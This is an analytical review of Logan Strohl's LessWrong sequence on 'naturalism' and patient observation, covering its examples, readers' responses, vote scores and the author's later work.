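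In *Introducing the Nuts and Bolts Of Naturalism*, Strohl (2023) later combined the three parts as "a long series of small, consistent efforts to observe openly and thoroughly". By that description, experienced commuters are only partly patient. They drive every morning, and rain, roadworks and hire cars give them some variety, but they mainly want to arrive, so they are not very open. If Strohl requires a lot of openness, drivers become a counterexample again. A little openness may be enough for driving, but Strohl doesn't say how much any subject needs.

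### Crystal

Strohl's most common advice to people with a long-standing personal problem is to stop trying to solve it for a while and investigate what is going on. *Patient Observation* includes parts of a conversation with a woman Strohl calls Crystal, who feared that she was a narcissist and asked what she should do. Strohl suggested that she put that question on hold for a good three months and instead ask what was actually happening, how she could tell, and which situations she cared about.

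Crystal thought this sounded smart, but said she would be more comfortable knowing she was a narcissist than being uncertain for three months. Strohl guessed that this was because things she cared about depended on the answer, and she couldn't prepare for either possibility without knowing which was true. Crystal agreed.

Strohl then explained the advice by conjecturing that if a problem has lasted most of a person's life, their way of thinking about it is probably wrong or incomplete. They would therefore learn more from an investigation that does not start from their concept of the problem, which for Crystal was narcissism. She asked what the difference would be.

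If Crystal started from the concept, she would ask how she would know if she were a narcissist, what would count for or against it, and what else might explain the same facts. She recognised herself in this approach, which Strohl calls "certainty seeking". In the alternative, "exploratory investigation", she would ask what it feels like to worry about being a narcissist and what seems to be at stake. For a week, she could write down each time something related to the worry happened, along with what was going on around her and in her head. Then she could look for whatever seemed most closely tied to what she cared about, and watch for that.

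Strohl thinks certainty seeking is the right approach when someone has good reason to believe they mostly understand the situation and only need to fill in details or settle one or two central claims. For example, someone who wonders whether the smoke alarm needs a new battery should just press the button. Strohl thinks nearly all inquiry benefits from moving between the two approaches, and that impatient people get stuck in certainty seeking because they already have a sketch and want to finish it.

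The conjecture is the closest Strohl comes to a rule for when to distrust a concept. It is plausible, since a person who understood their problem correctly would have had years to act on that understanding. But some problems last because they are hard to fix. A man who has known for twenty years that he drinks too much may be right about what is wrong. So the age of a problem is some evidence against the usual way of thinking about it, though probably less than Strohl's "very likely" implies.

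If Crystal were a narcissist, one symptom might be failing to notice how she affects other people, and those moments would be missing from her notes. A friend or a clinician could see some of them. Strohl doesn't advise against asking such people, and doesn't say whether Crystal tried the three months or what she found.

### Tapping a leg

Strohl tells new students almost nothing about what the sequence contains. Strohl admits this may be a mistake, but doesn't know a short explanation that would work, so relies on their trust and starts them on habits. In the comments on *Naturalism*, Strohl says one of the first things students have to do is nothing. Those who go for walks switch their phones to airplane mode, and those who take the subway leave their books in their bags, because "direct observation only happens in spaces that are not already full".

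A student who wants to study confusion then taps their leg every time they notice they are confused. Each day they write a few words about it in a log book. They also predict what noticing confusion will be like, including the situation they will be in and how they will recognise it, and compare this with what happens. The predictions are important because they can show the student that an idea is wrong, which repetition alone does not do.

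The programme has taken about three months, and Strohl never moves on from these habits. When they meet, Strohl and the student discuss how the past week's practice went, what was too demanding to keep up, and how the student could slow down. They stop meeting when the student no longer seems to need Strohl to ask about these things.

One reader who tried the leg tap kept tapping confidently and then wondering whether they had been confused. After a couple of days they realised that part of them was tapping whenever they didn't know something, while another part objected that this was different from being confused. They had not clearly separated ignorance from a failed prediction. The discovery was small, but it was the kind Strohl hopes for, because the reader found a fault in their original concept.

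Another reader found it overwhelming to be mindful all the time and take notes. Strohl advised them to "start light, stay sustainable". Some people want to start the evening journal, the pocket notebook and the weekly blocks of time for investigation and analysis all at once, but most do better with a single habit, such as tapping a leg when they notice a chance to exchange money for time, with no need to analyse anything. Strohl says the tap becomes automatic and the moments then seem to last longer, as if under a microscope. The notebook can wait until the tapping is easy.

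Strohl calls this habit a TAP, short for trigger-action plan, which means deciding in advance to respond to a particular cue with a particular action. A later reply cites Duncan Sabien's essay *Concentration of Force* (2021), which gives the example of someone who ate too many Oreos and learned to decide about them outside the grocery store, where saying no takes much less effort than in front of the shelf. A commenter on that essay objected that the hard part is finding out which moments matter, since people walk into supermarkets hundreds of times without suspecting that entering is one of those moments. Strohl's version helps with this because the only action is to register that something happened, and after a few weeks of taps a person should have a better idea of when it happens.

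Good evidence supports plans of this form. *Trigger-Action Planning*, from the Center for Applied Rationality's handbook, cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which such plans were on average 0.65 standard deviations more effective than control interventions. So people can probably learn to tap a leg on cue, but Strohl's only evidence that three months of tapping will teach them much about confusion is the experience of a fairly small number of students.

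Close observation doesn't suit everyone. In the comments on *How To Observe Abstract Objects*, Strohl estimates that about one in twenty of the people who had tried the exercise with a concrete object depended in some way on not looking too closely. Strohl suspects that most of them are autistic people who cope with too much sensation by shutting nearly all of it out, but bases this largely on a detailed conversation with one person.

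### Where morels grow

Strohl closes the sequence with a thought experiment. Readers choose a problem they want to understand much better, such as a career decision or how they spend time with their children. Strohl asks them to pause and count to twelve in case something comes to mind. They then imagine having no internet, no expert to ask, and no books except the ones they write.

To get to know morel mushrooms, Strohl would go to a Midwestern forest in spring, around the time the mayapples bloom, and look under old hardwood trees in damp places where the autumn leaves have partly rotted. Strohl then asks readers what the "natural habitat" of their own problem is, where they could go to meet it, and what might stop them from being open to it when they do. Strohl also asks which small habits, like an athlete's habit of always taking the stairs, would bring them into contact with it often.

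The morel hunter already knows a great deal, and Strohl, who grew up hunting mushrooms, presumably learned some of it from other people. A beginner without books or experts might search the wrong woods for years. Strohl allows for this by asking readers who don't know the habitat to make a best guess and consider how they could tell they were getting closer. Even so, the example supports asking an expert where to look, probably more than Strohl intended.

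One reader wanted to apply the idea to jealousy and nationalism, but was not satisfied with watching people who felt these things or inducing the feelings in themselves. Strohl began to ask what the reader wanted to understand that their own jealousy wouldn't show them, then withdrew the question because answering it might harden the reader's preconceptions. Strohl instead asked where the reader might come across something crucial if they could send their senses there. The first ideas were a dance party for jealousy and a political rally for nationalism. A rally is a reasonable place to start, though much of nationalism is in quieter places, such as schoolbooks and border controls.

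### Does open attention pay for its time?

The most useful criticism of patience comes from a reader who likes the idea. They had read *Patient Observation* three times, and each time had forgotten the three parts and was glad to find them again, because each suggested a manageable way to improve. Openness was the hardest for them, usually because they were bored, wanted to get back to the action, or felt defensive, rather than because they craved certainty. When they had recently answered a comment, they had felt a need to make clear that they had already thought of its point, and later noticed that they had lost a chance to learn what the commenter had seen.

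The reader separated two things that Strohl's word "openness" covers. They were convinced that it helps to look from many angles without tunnel vision, but not that it helps to look at nothing in particular, without any goal. They expected goalless looking to do some good, but less than more directed attention, and the raven's acrobatics didn't seem "that useful" to them.

Strohl's account partly answers this. Strohl compares openness to a canvas and says that people should use most of their purposefulness to choose where to take it. Crystal's week of notes would follow this advice, since she would write down only what bore on her worry but would not decide in advance what it meant. The leg tap is directed in the same way. The raven is a poor example of either, because Strohl had no question in mind and got lucky, and would not have included a walk without a raven in the essay.

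The time the method takes is still a drawback. SarahNibs, who worked through *How To Observe Abstract Objects*, had some good new thoughts but wasn't sure they were better or more numerous than those an hour of ordinary thinking would have produced, and guessed that with practice the same thoughts might come in ten or fifteen minutes. If so, the benefits come slowly, and a person would have to put in much of the time before finding out whether the method is worth it for them.

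### Newts and mirrors

Raemon, another LessWrong reader, raised a broader doubt in the comments on *Naturalism*. The post is full of newts, dirt and stars, and getting patiently curious about those seemed like a very inefficient way to make progress on what Raemon was trying to work out. Raemon already saw the value of observing one's own thinking, and suspected that Strohl's idea should also apply to JavaScript, machine learning and abstract mathematics. A JavaScript codebase seemed to Raemon to be a map in one sense and a territory in another. Raemon was most confused about research into things that don't exist yet, such as AI alignment research.

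Strohl replied, with many warnings about being sleepy and unsure of the wording, that the sentence applies to more or less everything. Newts are special, Strohl says, because it is "very hard to cheat" at them. People can quickly make up anything about an operatic overture, but anyone who studies a newt in good faith will keep finding that it differs from what they imagined. Strohl ranks things by how much human design they contain, from newts and meteorites, through programming languages, to Facebook and novels. Someone in a city may spend nearly all their time with designed things, which Strohl compares to living in a room made of mirrors. Strohl advises learning to observe far away from the mirrors and then coming back. The work is aimed, "eventually, probably", at alignment research.

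This gives Raemon a fairly clear answer about mathematics. Strohl counts geometry as nature, and probably number theory too, because the size of the largest pair of twin primes, if there is one, depends no more on what people think than the number of spots on a newt does. (Strohl adds that "my so called math background barely exists".)

The answer about JavaScript is less convincing. A program is entirely a human product, but it is hard to cheat at because a programmer who misunderstands the code will often see it crash within seconds. Many mistaken beliefs about newts would last much longer. Facebook reflects its builders' decisions, so it isn't much of a mirror for anyone else and can easily surprise them. The important factor seems to be how readily a thing exposes a mistake, which is how Strohl elsewhere explains directness, and human design is only a rough guide to that.

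Strohl gave a better answer to a reader who wanted to understand artificial neural networks. Strohl knew very little about them, but pointed out that reading about networks is very different from giving one chosen inputs and analysing the outputs, or working out a property it should have and then checking. Strohl would start by building the simplest thing that technically counts as a neural network, and was soon planning an artificial neuron made of marbles, pipes and balanced buckets. Another commenter saw the same spirit in Chris Olah, who responded to claims that networks were inscrutable by studying them closely. *Zoom In* (2020), which Olah wrote with colleagues, proposed spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections.

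Strohl's advice to start with newts assumes that the skill transfers from newts to research. The only evidence Strohl offers is personal experience of growing up as a naturalist. Raemon later tried a version of Strohl's object exercise at a workshop on solving physics problems, and it fell flat. One participant said it felt quite different from the main focus of the day. Raemon blamed the execution, which had left out two steps, and had more success on later days by bringing up variations in individual conversations when they were relevant to someone's problem. In the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, Oliver Habryka had also favoured work that starts from the curiosities and problems people already have. Raemon's experience and Habryka's view both suggest that an alignment researcher might do better to begin with a small piece of their own research than with a newt.

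Strohl's reply doesn't address things that don't exist yet. Under Strohl's conditions, a person can only make contact with something that is present, and a future AI system isn't. Strohl came a little closer to addressing this that September in *How To Observe Abstract Objects*, which lists "the future" among the abstract things a person might observe and says that such things are nearly always "sort of present". A researcher can observe today's systems and their own expectations about later ones, and can observe more if Benya is right that careful reasoning can count as observation. But if a later system behaves in a way that no present system does and that nobody's reasoning anticipates, patience won't reveal that behavior before someone builds the system.

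## How readers and Strohl judged the sequence

Soon after the last post came out, a LessWrong moderator curated the whole series, which means recommending it to the site's readers. The moderator thought it contained "a quite core part of rationality" and that anyone hoping to improve should try it, but admitted to not having had time to do so yet. (Strohl was replying to this when joking that the posts contained hardly any guidance.) The endorsement shows that an experienced reader found the essays persuasive, but it doesn't show that the practice works.

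### Scores and votes

LessWrong members vote posts up or down, and votes from members with a good record on the site count for more. These are the posts' scores on two dates, along with the number of comments in March 2026. The earlier scores come from the series page, *Intro to Naturalism*, and the later ones from the *Naturalism* index.

| Post | 1 November 2025 | 23 March 2026 | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
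| *Orientation* | 188 | 193 | 23 |
| *Knowing* | 97 | 101 | 12 |
| *The Territory* | 135 | 138 | 12 |
| *Interlude: On Realness* | 63 | 65 | 8 |
| *Observation* | 85 | 86 | 23 |
| *Direct Observation* | 44 | 45 | 7 |
| *Patient Observation* | 129 | 130 | 4 |
| *Naturalism* | 95 | 95 | 22 |

People were still voting four years after publication. *Orientation* had 178 points on LessWrong in July 2025 and gained 15 more in about eight months. It probably leads the others largely because it came first, since many people start a series and don't finish it. But *Patient Observation* came seventh and has the third-highest score, so position doesn't explain everything. *Direct Observation* has the lowest score, although it explains the word that gives Strohl's sentence most of its substance. The scores also don't show whether voters enjoyed the prose or spent three months on the leg-tapping exercise.

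The site's annual review is a somewhat better test, because members look back at posts after at least a year. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, LessWrong had 5,330 posts in 2022. Members could review the 363 posts with at least two preliminary votes, and then vote on the 168 that somebody had reviewed. Each voter had 500 points and could rate a post as good (1), important (4) or extremely important (9), or vote against it.

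In the end, 161 posts had a positive total. The organisers numbered them from 0, so *Orientation*, at number 51, came 52nd and missed the top 50 by two places. LessWrong celebrated the top 50 with a special presentation. *Patient Observation* came 125th, and Strohl's workshop *How To Observe Abstract Objects* came 140th.

The other six posts in the series were not on the ballot, apparently because nobody had reviewed them, so their absence is not evidence of what voters thought of them. Both reviews of *Orientation*, one of them by Strohl, discussed the whole series, so some people who voted for *Orientation* may have been voting for the series.

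Finishing 52nd is a good result for a post that promises no evidence or instructions, and it shows that a fair number of regulars still valued the post after a year or more. They also ranked it nine places above *Trigger-Action Planning*, which describes a technique backed by 94 studies, so they were evidently not ranking posts by the strength of their evidence.

### Who the series is for

The other review in *Intro to Naturalism* praised the series as "wholly legible and welcoming" to people unlike LessWrong's usual readers. The reviewer thought the site's mission tends to attract people who are intelligent, fond of systems and not very concerned with social harmony, which makes it harder for others to join in. The reviewer considered the series' openness especially valuable because a good future will require cooperation on a huge scale.

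The examples of the watches, the cat and the walk in the park make the posts easy to start reading without a technical background. But the reviewer didn't mention any readers from outside LessWrong's usual audience, and some regular readers had trouble with the posts, including those confused by the name "naturalism".

In a LessWrong discussion about patience, one commenter argued that Strohl's writing gets surprisingly little engagement because it suits a leisurely pace. The commenter guessed that Strohl would get about 30% more discussion and upvotes if LessWrong were 15% more patient. They also thought that more than 85% of the site's readers don't know to give an unfamiliar author the patience needed to see any value in Strohl's work.

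Another commenter replied that people have a limited budget of patience. Someone who spends an hour on an article of unclear value has less patience left for everything else. Finding out what deserves patience also takes patience, so it may be better to sample six things briefly and then spend longer on the best. On this view, writers help readers by making the value of their work easy to sample. The first commenter agreed that people have to budget their patience, but added that they can also build up more of it. This commenter had no real plan for helping people know when to use it.

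The reply about budgets seems right about this series. *Orientation* asks readers to "savor this sequence, not scarf it" and tells them that it won't explain when or why naturalism matters. Someone choosing among six things to read has little reason to pick it. The missing explanation also strengthens the complaint that the series never states its purpose. The reader who made that complaint was worried about comprehension as well as motivation, because people who don't know what a technique is for can't easily tell whether they are doing it correctly. Strohl's warning makes the omission honest, but it doesn't help readers check their practice.

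### What readers said it changed

One reader liked *Orientation* because it pulled together things they already believed. They had been practising qi gong and had found it very easy to think they knew what they were feeling in their body, but a lot of work to begin noticing it. Agreement like this is weak evidence that the posts teach anything new.

The reader who at first found it "scary" to give up frames also noticed themselves trying to skip ahead in the second half of *Orientation*, and wrote that they wanted "cached answers, damn it". They later lost the fear and worried less about remembering every detail. They credited this partly to Strohl's comments in a Facebook discussion, so the essays alone may not have been enough.

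Another reader described themselves as a learning system that has to divide its time between planning as if its picture of the world were correct and trying things to test that picture. They said they had spent far too much time planning. The series seemed to them a fun way to do more testing, and they hoped to report back in a few months, though they thought they would very likely fall back into old habits.

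The reader who kept forgetting the three parts of patience had gone further and was deliberately trying to become more patient. In *Patient Observation*, they describe practising a skill slowly, to perform it perfectly and study their mistakes, but finding that they just wanted to do it fast. They suggested that Strohl publish the part on perceptual dexterity as a separate post and write more short pieces to keep reminding people to observe patiently. That seems like good advice, since even this sympathetic reader needed reminding.

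These reports are sincere and mostly favourable, but they describe intentions and small discoveries. None of the readers describes solving a problem through patient, direct observation after other methods had failed.

### Strohl's own review

Strohl's review, written about two years after the series, opens by describing a room covered in giant sticky notes, each an attempt to remember some detail of the approach. The series' central sentence sketched the approach as a whole. Strohl still thought the sentence accurate and close to complete, and said of the series that "it may be the best thing I've done so far". Strohl is the best judge of whether the sentence summarises the practice, but it could summarise the practice well and still be false.

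Strohl also called the series "far from adequate" and doubted that it was worth much on its own. Strohl wrote it mostly as a personal aid, and published it because funders can reasonably be patient for only so long. Strohl compared it to a sextant, which a captain needs to stay on course but is not a boat or even a map.

Strohl expected that any later version might have a new name and would concentrate on how people think, because Strohl knows this subject best. Strohl would still like to see others test the approach in fields from AI alignment to metallurgy. A later version would also reverse the order of publication. Strohl considers going from concrete to abstract "almost always" the correct way to write, but couldn't manage to write anything in that order, and so published the abstract discussion first, then the instructions, then the demonstrations. In the closing post, *Naturalism*,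 Strohl complains of being exhausted by "all this abstraction".

The new order would probably address the complaint about purpose better than an added statement would. Readers who had first seen Strohl use the method on a real difficulty would know roughly what it was for, and could check words like "direct" against that example.

Strohl was least satisfied with the account of patience. Strohl had not seen the idea clearly enough when writing about it, and thought that "patience" might be the wrong word or might cover too many ideas. A better account would also have to include praise for efficiency, quick iteration and decisiveness. Strohl had recently claimed to be at war with the sillier versions of start-up culture, but did not think people could embrace patience wholeheartedly until they knew what would happen to the benefits of speed. One reader especially wanted to see this better account,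 because so much was happening so fast that they could tell they needed some kind of patience but didn't know how to relate to it.

This gap is more serious than the choice of name. Three months of watching may be too long for someone with a decision due next week. A programmer who writes something crude, runs it and sees it fail has also made contact with the territory, and quickly. In the original account, Strohl contrasts patience with rushing but says little about cases where haste produces more observations.

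### Spider silk

The largest change Strohl foresaw concerns *Interlude: On Realness*, which Strohl and at least one other person consider the most important post in the series. It is also the least connected to the other posts and has the second-lowest score. Strohl presents it as an unfinished investigation into what it feels like to lower the map.

One morning at college, half asleep in a poetry lecture, Strohl looked out the window at a branch covered in spider silk. The strands moved in the breeze, and sunlight seemed to drip down them. Strohl remembers nothing of the lecture, but the tree seemed more real than anything else from the previous month. Strohl calls this quality "realness" and has spent years collecting and comparing experiences that have it.

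Strohl stays closer to the original thought when writing a journal than when writing an essay. When journaling, Strohl writes a thought down more or less as it comes and checks the wording only against a sense of what seems right and good. An essay also requires predicting what readers will think, and what they will think Strohl meant. With enough readers to worry about, Strohl can lose track of the original thought entirely. Talking to one particular friend, or "journaling" in another browser tab, brings it back, which feels to Strohl like looking up in the park and seeing the creek.

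Strohl's best guess is that in all such experiences, the person isn't focusing strongly on the map and is perhaps also engaged. Engagement seems necessary, because a person dozing through a lecture may not be paying attention to a map either.

A reader who analyses data argued that realness can't come just from abandoning interpretations, since some processing has to happen before anyone can engage with a thing at all. Raw data, the reader wrote, is incomprehensible, and simple summary statistics throw away everything useful. But after just the right transformation, on the right scale, the data clearly turns out to be a mixture of a uniform and a normal distribution, "and then it feels real".

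Strohl can accept most of this, because the guess is about where attention goes, not how much processing has happened. An analyst can look at a transformed graph and still be attending to the data. But a pattern from a badly chosen transformation could presumably feel just as real, so the feeling can't replace a check on whether the pattern is there.

Other readers proposed different explanations, and one thought that realness was the absence of trickery. This reader was bothered by fake wood and fake brick because they imitate other materials, which moss doesn't do. That fits the essay, where the wish to impress gets in the way, but it doesn't explain why one branch should stand out on one morning.

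Another reader suggested surprise as an explanation, on the theory that the brain turns up the senses when something unexpected happens. This reader had driven past a helicopter practising hovering about twenty yards away, but said it felt like being in a film, or watching one. They wondered whether this was derealization, the sense that one's surroundings are unreal. Their example therefore suggests that surprise can make things feel less real. Writing in a journal also isn't usually surprising.

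One reader's experience suggests that people can produce the feeling on purpose. The reader had brought on something similar fairly consistently during walks inspired by original seeing, by getting curious about things like the marks on pavements. The reader wondered whether the marks were lichen, whether they were raised, and why they were round and spaced out, but never looked up the answers. The walks therefore brought realness without much knowledge of the marks, which is a reason for caution about putting realness at the centre of a method for knowing things.

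### Instructions and demonstrations

In a review, Strohl describes the series as the first of four parts. The second part gives instructions, which Strohl calls "the step-by-step how-to", as opposed to the worldview, in *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism*. Strohl published most of its ten posts in April and May 2023, but the highest-scoring, *Investigating Fabrication*, is from 2021. It is a demonstration in which Strohl reports on trying to learn, for personal use, an idea from Duncan Sabien's essay on "fabricated options". It has 113 points, while the other nine have between 47 and 78. Its age may have helped, but the difference fits Strohl's view that readers do better with something concrete.

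Strohl (2023) closes the instructions in *Look At What's In Front Of You* by redefining naturalism as a method of investigation that focuses on the points in daily life "where subjective experience intersects with crucial information". Strohl adds that the curriculum is only one way of observing patiently and directly, adapted to Strohl's own mind and to the unusual people willing to work with Strohl.

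The post also lists cases in which naturalism is often the wrong tool, much as *Patient Observation* acknowledged that certainty seeking is often the right approach. These are cases where experts can easily supply the answer, where a problem is technical and doesn't require people to change how they understand it, or where people are certain that they need only a yes or a no. The list largely addresses the objection of a reader who would rather open a biology textbook than stare at the dog. The last condition is harder to apply, because Crystal also wanted a yes or a no.

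The third part consists of worked studies. One from November 2023 is about spaciousness in partner dancing. The next, *The Sense Of Physical Necessity* (Strohl, 2024), studies "Hug the Query", an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky advises people to look for evidence as close as possible to the original question, so that they can set more remote arguments aside. This advice is closely related to Strohl's concept of processing distance.

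Strohl found the advice fairly ordinary and wanted to know what makes some people follow it without having heard it. Someone who wants to cross a creek will step from stone to stone without needing a rule about stones. People often read an essay, decide it is important and change nothing. Strohl thinks that turning the essay into a single trigger-action plan is a superficial remedy, and that an important idea may deserve mastery.

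Strohl warns that the concepts in this study are unfinished and probably flawed, but stands by the broad outline of the process. Strohl also expects the study to interest only people who have a reason to consult it, like a user manual. A demonstration by the method's inventor can show what a complete study looks like, which the first series could not, but not how often other people would succeed.

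The fourth part, which Strohl labels "THE ACTUAL GOAL", is a practical guide that would combine the other three, perhaps as a book. At the time of the review it had no title or funding, and Strohl thought that work on teaching and collaboration might have to come first. As of March 2026, Strohl's newest post on the LessWrong index was part four of the "Hug the Query" study, from 7 March 2024.

Strohl has since turned to other subjects. On 1 January 2026, Strohl announced on the long-running blog *Agenty Duck* a move to the newsletter platform Substack, where the posts deliberately have no set topic. Reletter's listing for *Logan's Substack* shows recent pieces on seasonal affective disorder, ketamine therapy and theism.

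One of the newsletter essays, *My Unplugging*, comes close to the old theme without using the word "naturalism". It describes Strohl's two and a half months with a basic phone instead of a smartphone. Most of the benefit came from awkward moments, such as having to study a paper map before leaving the house, because each was a chance to learn how much of ordinary life depends on a connected device. Strohl still values convenience and efficiency, but wants to experience both them and the alternatives directly before choosing. Strohl reports being more curious and less often overwhelmed, but fears losing some dear friends who live far away and communicate too fast.
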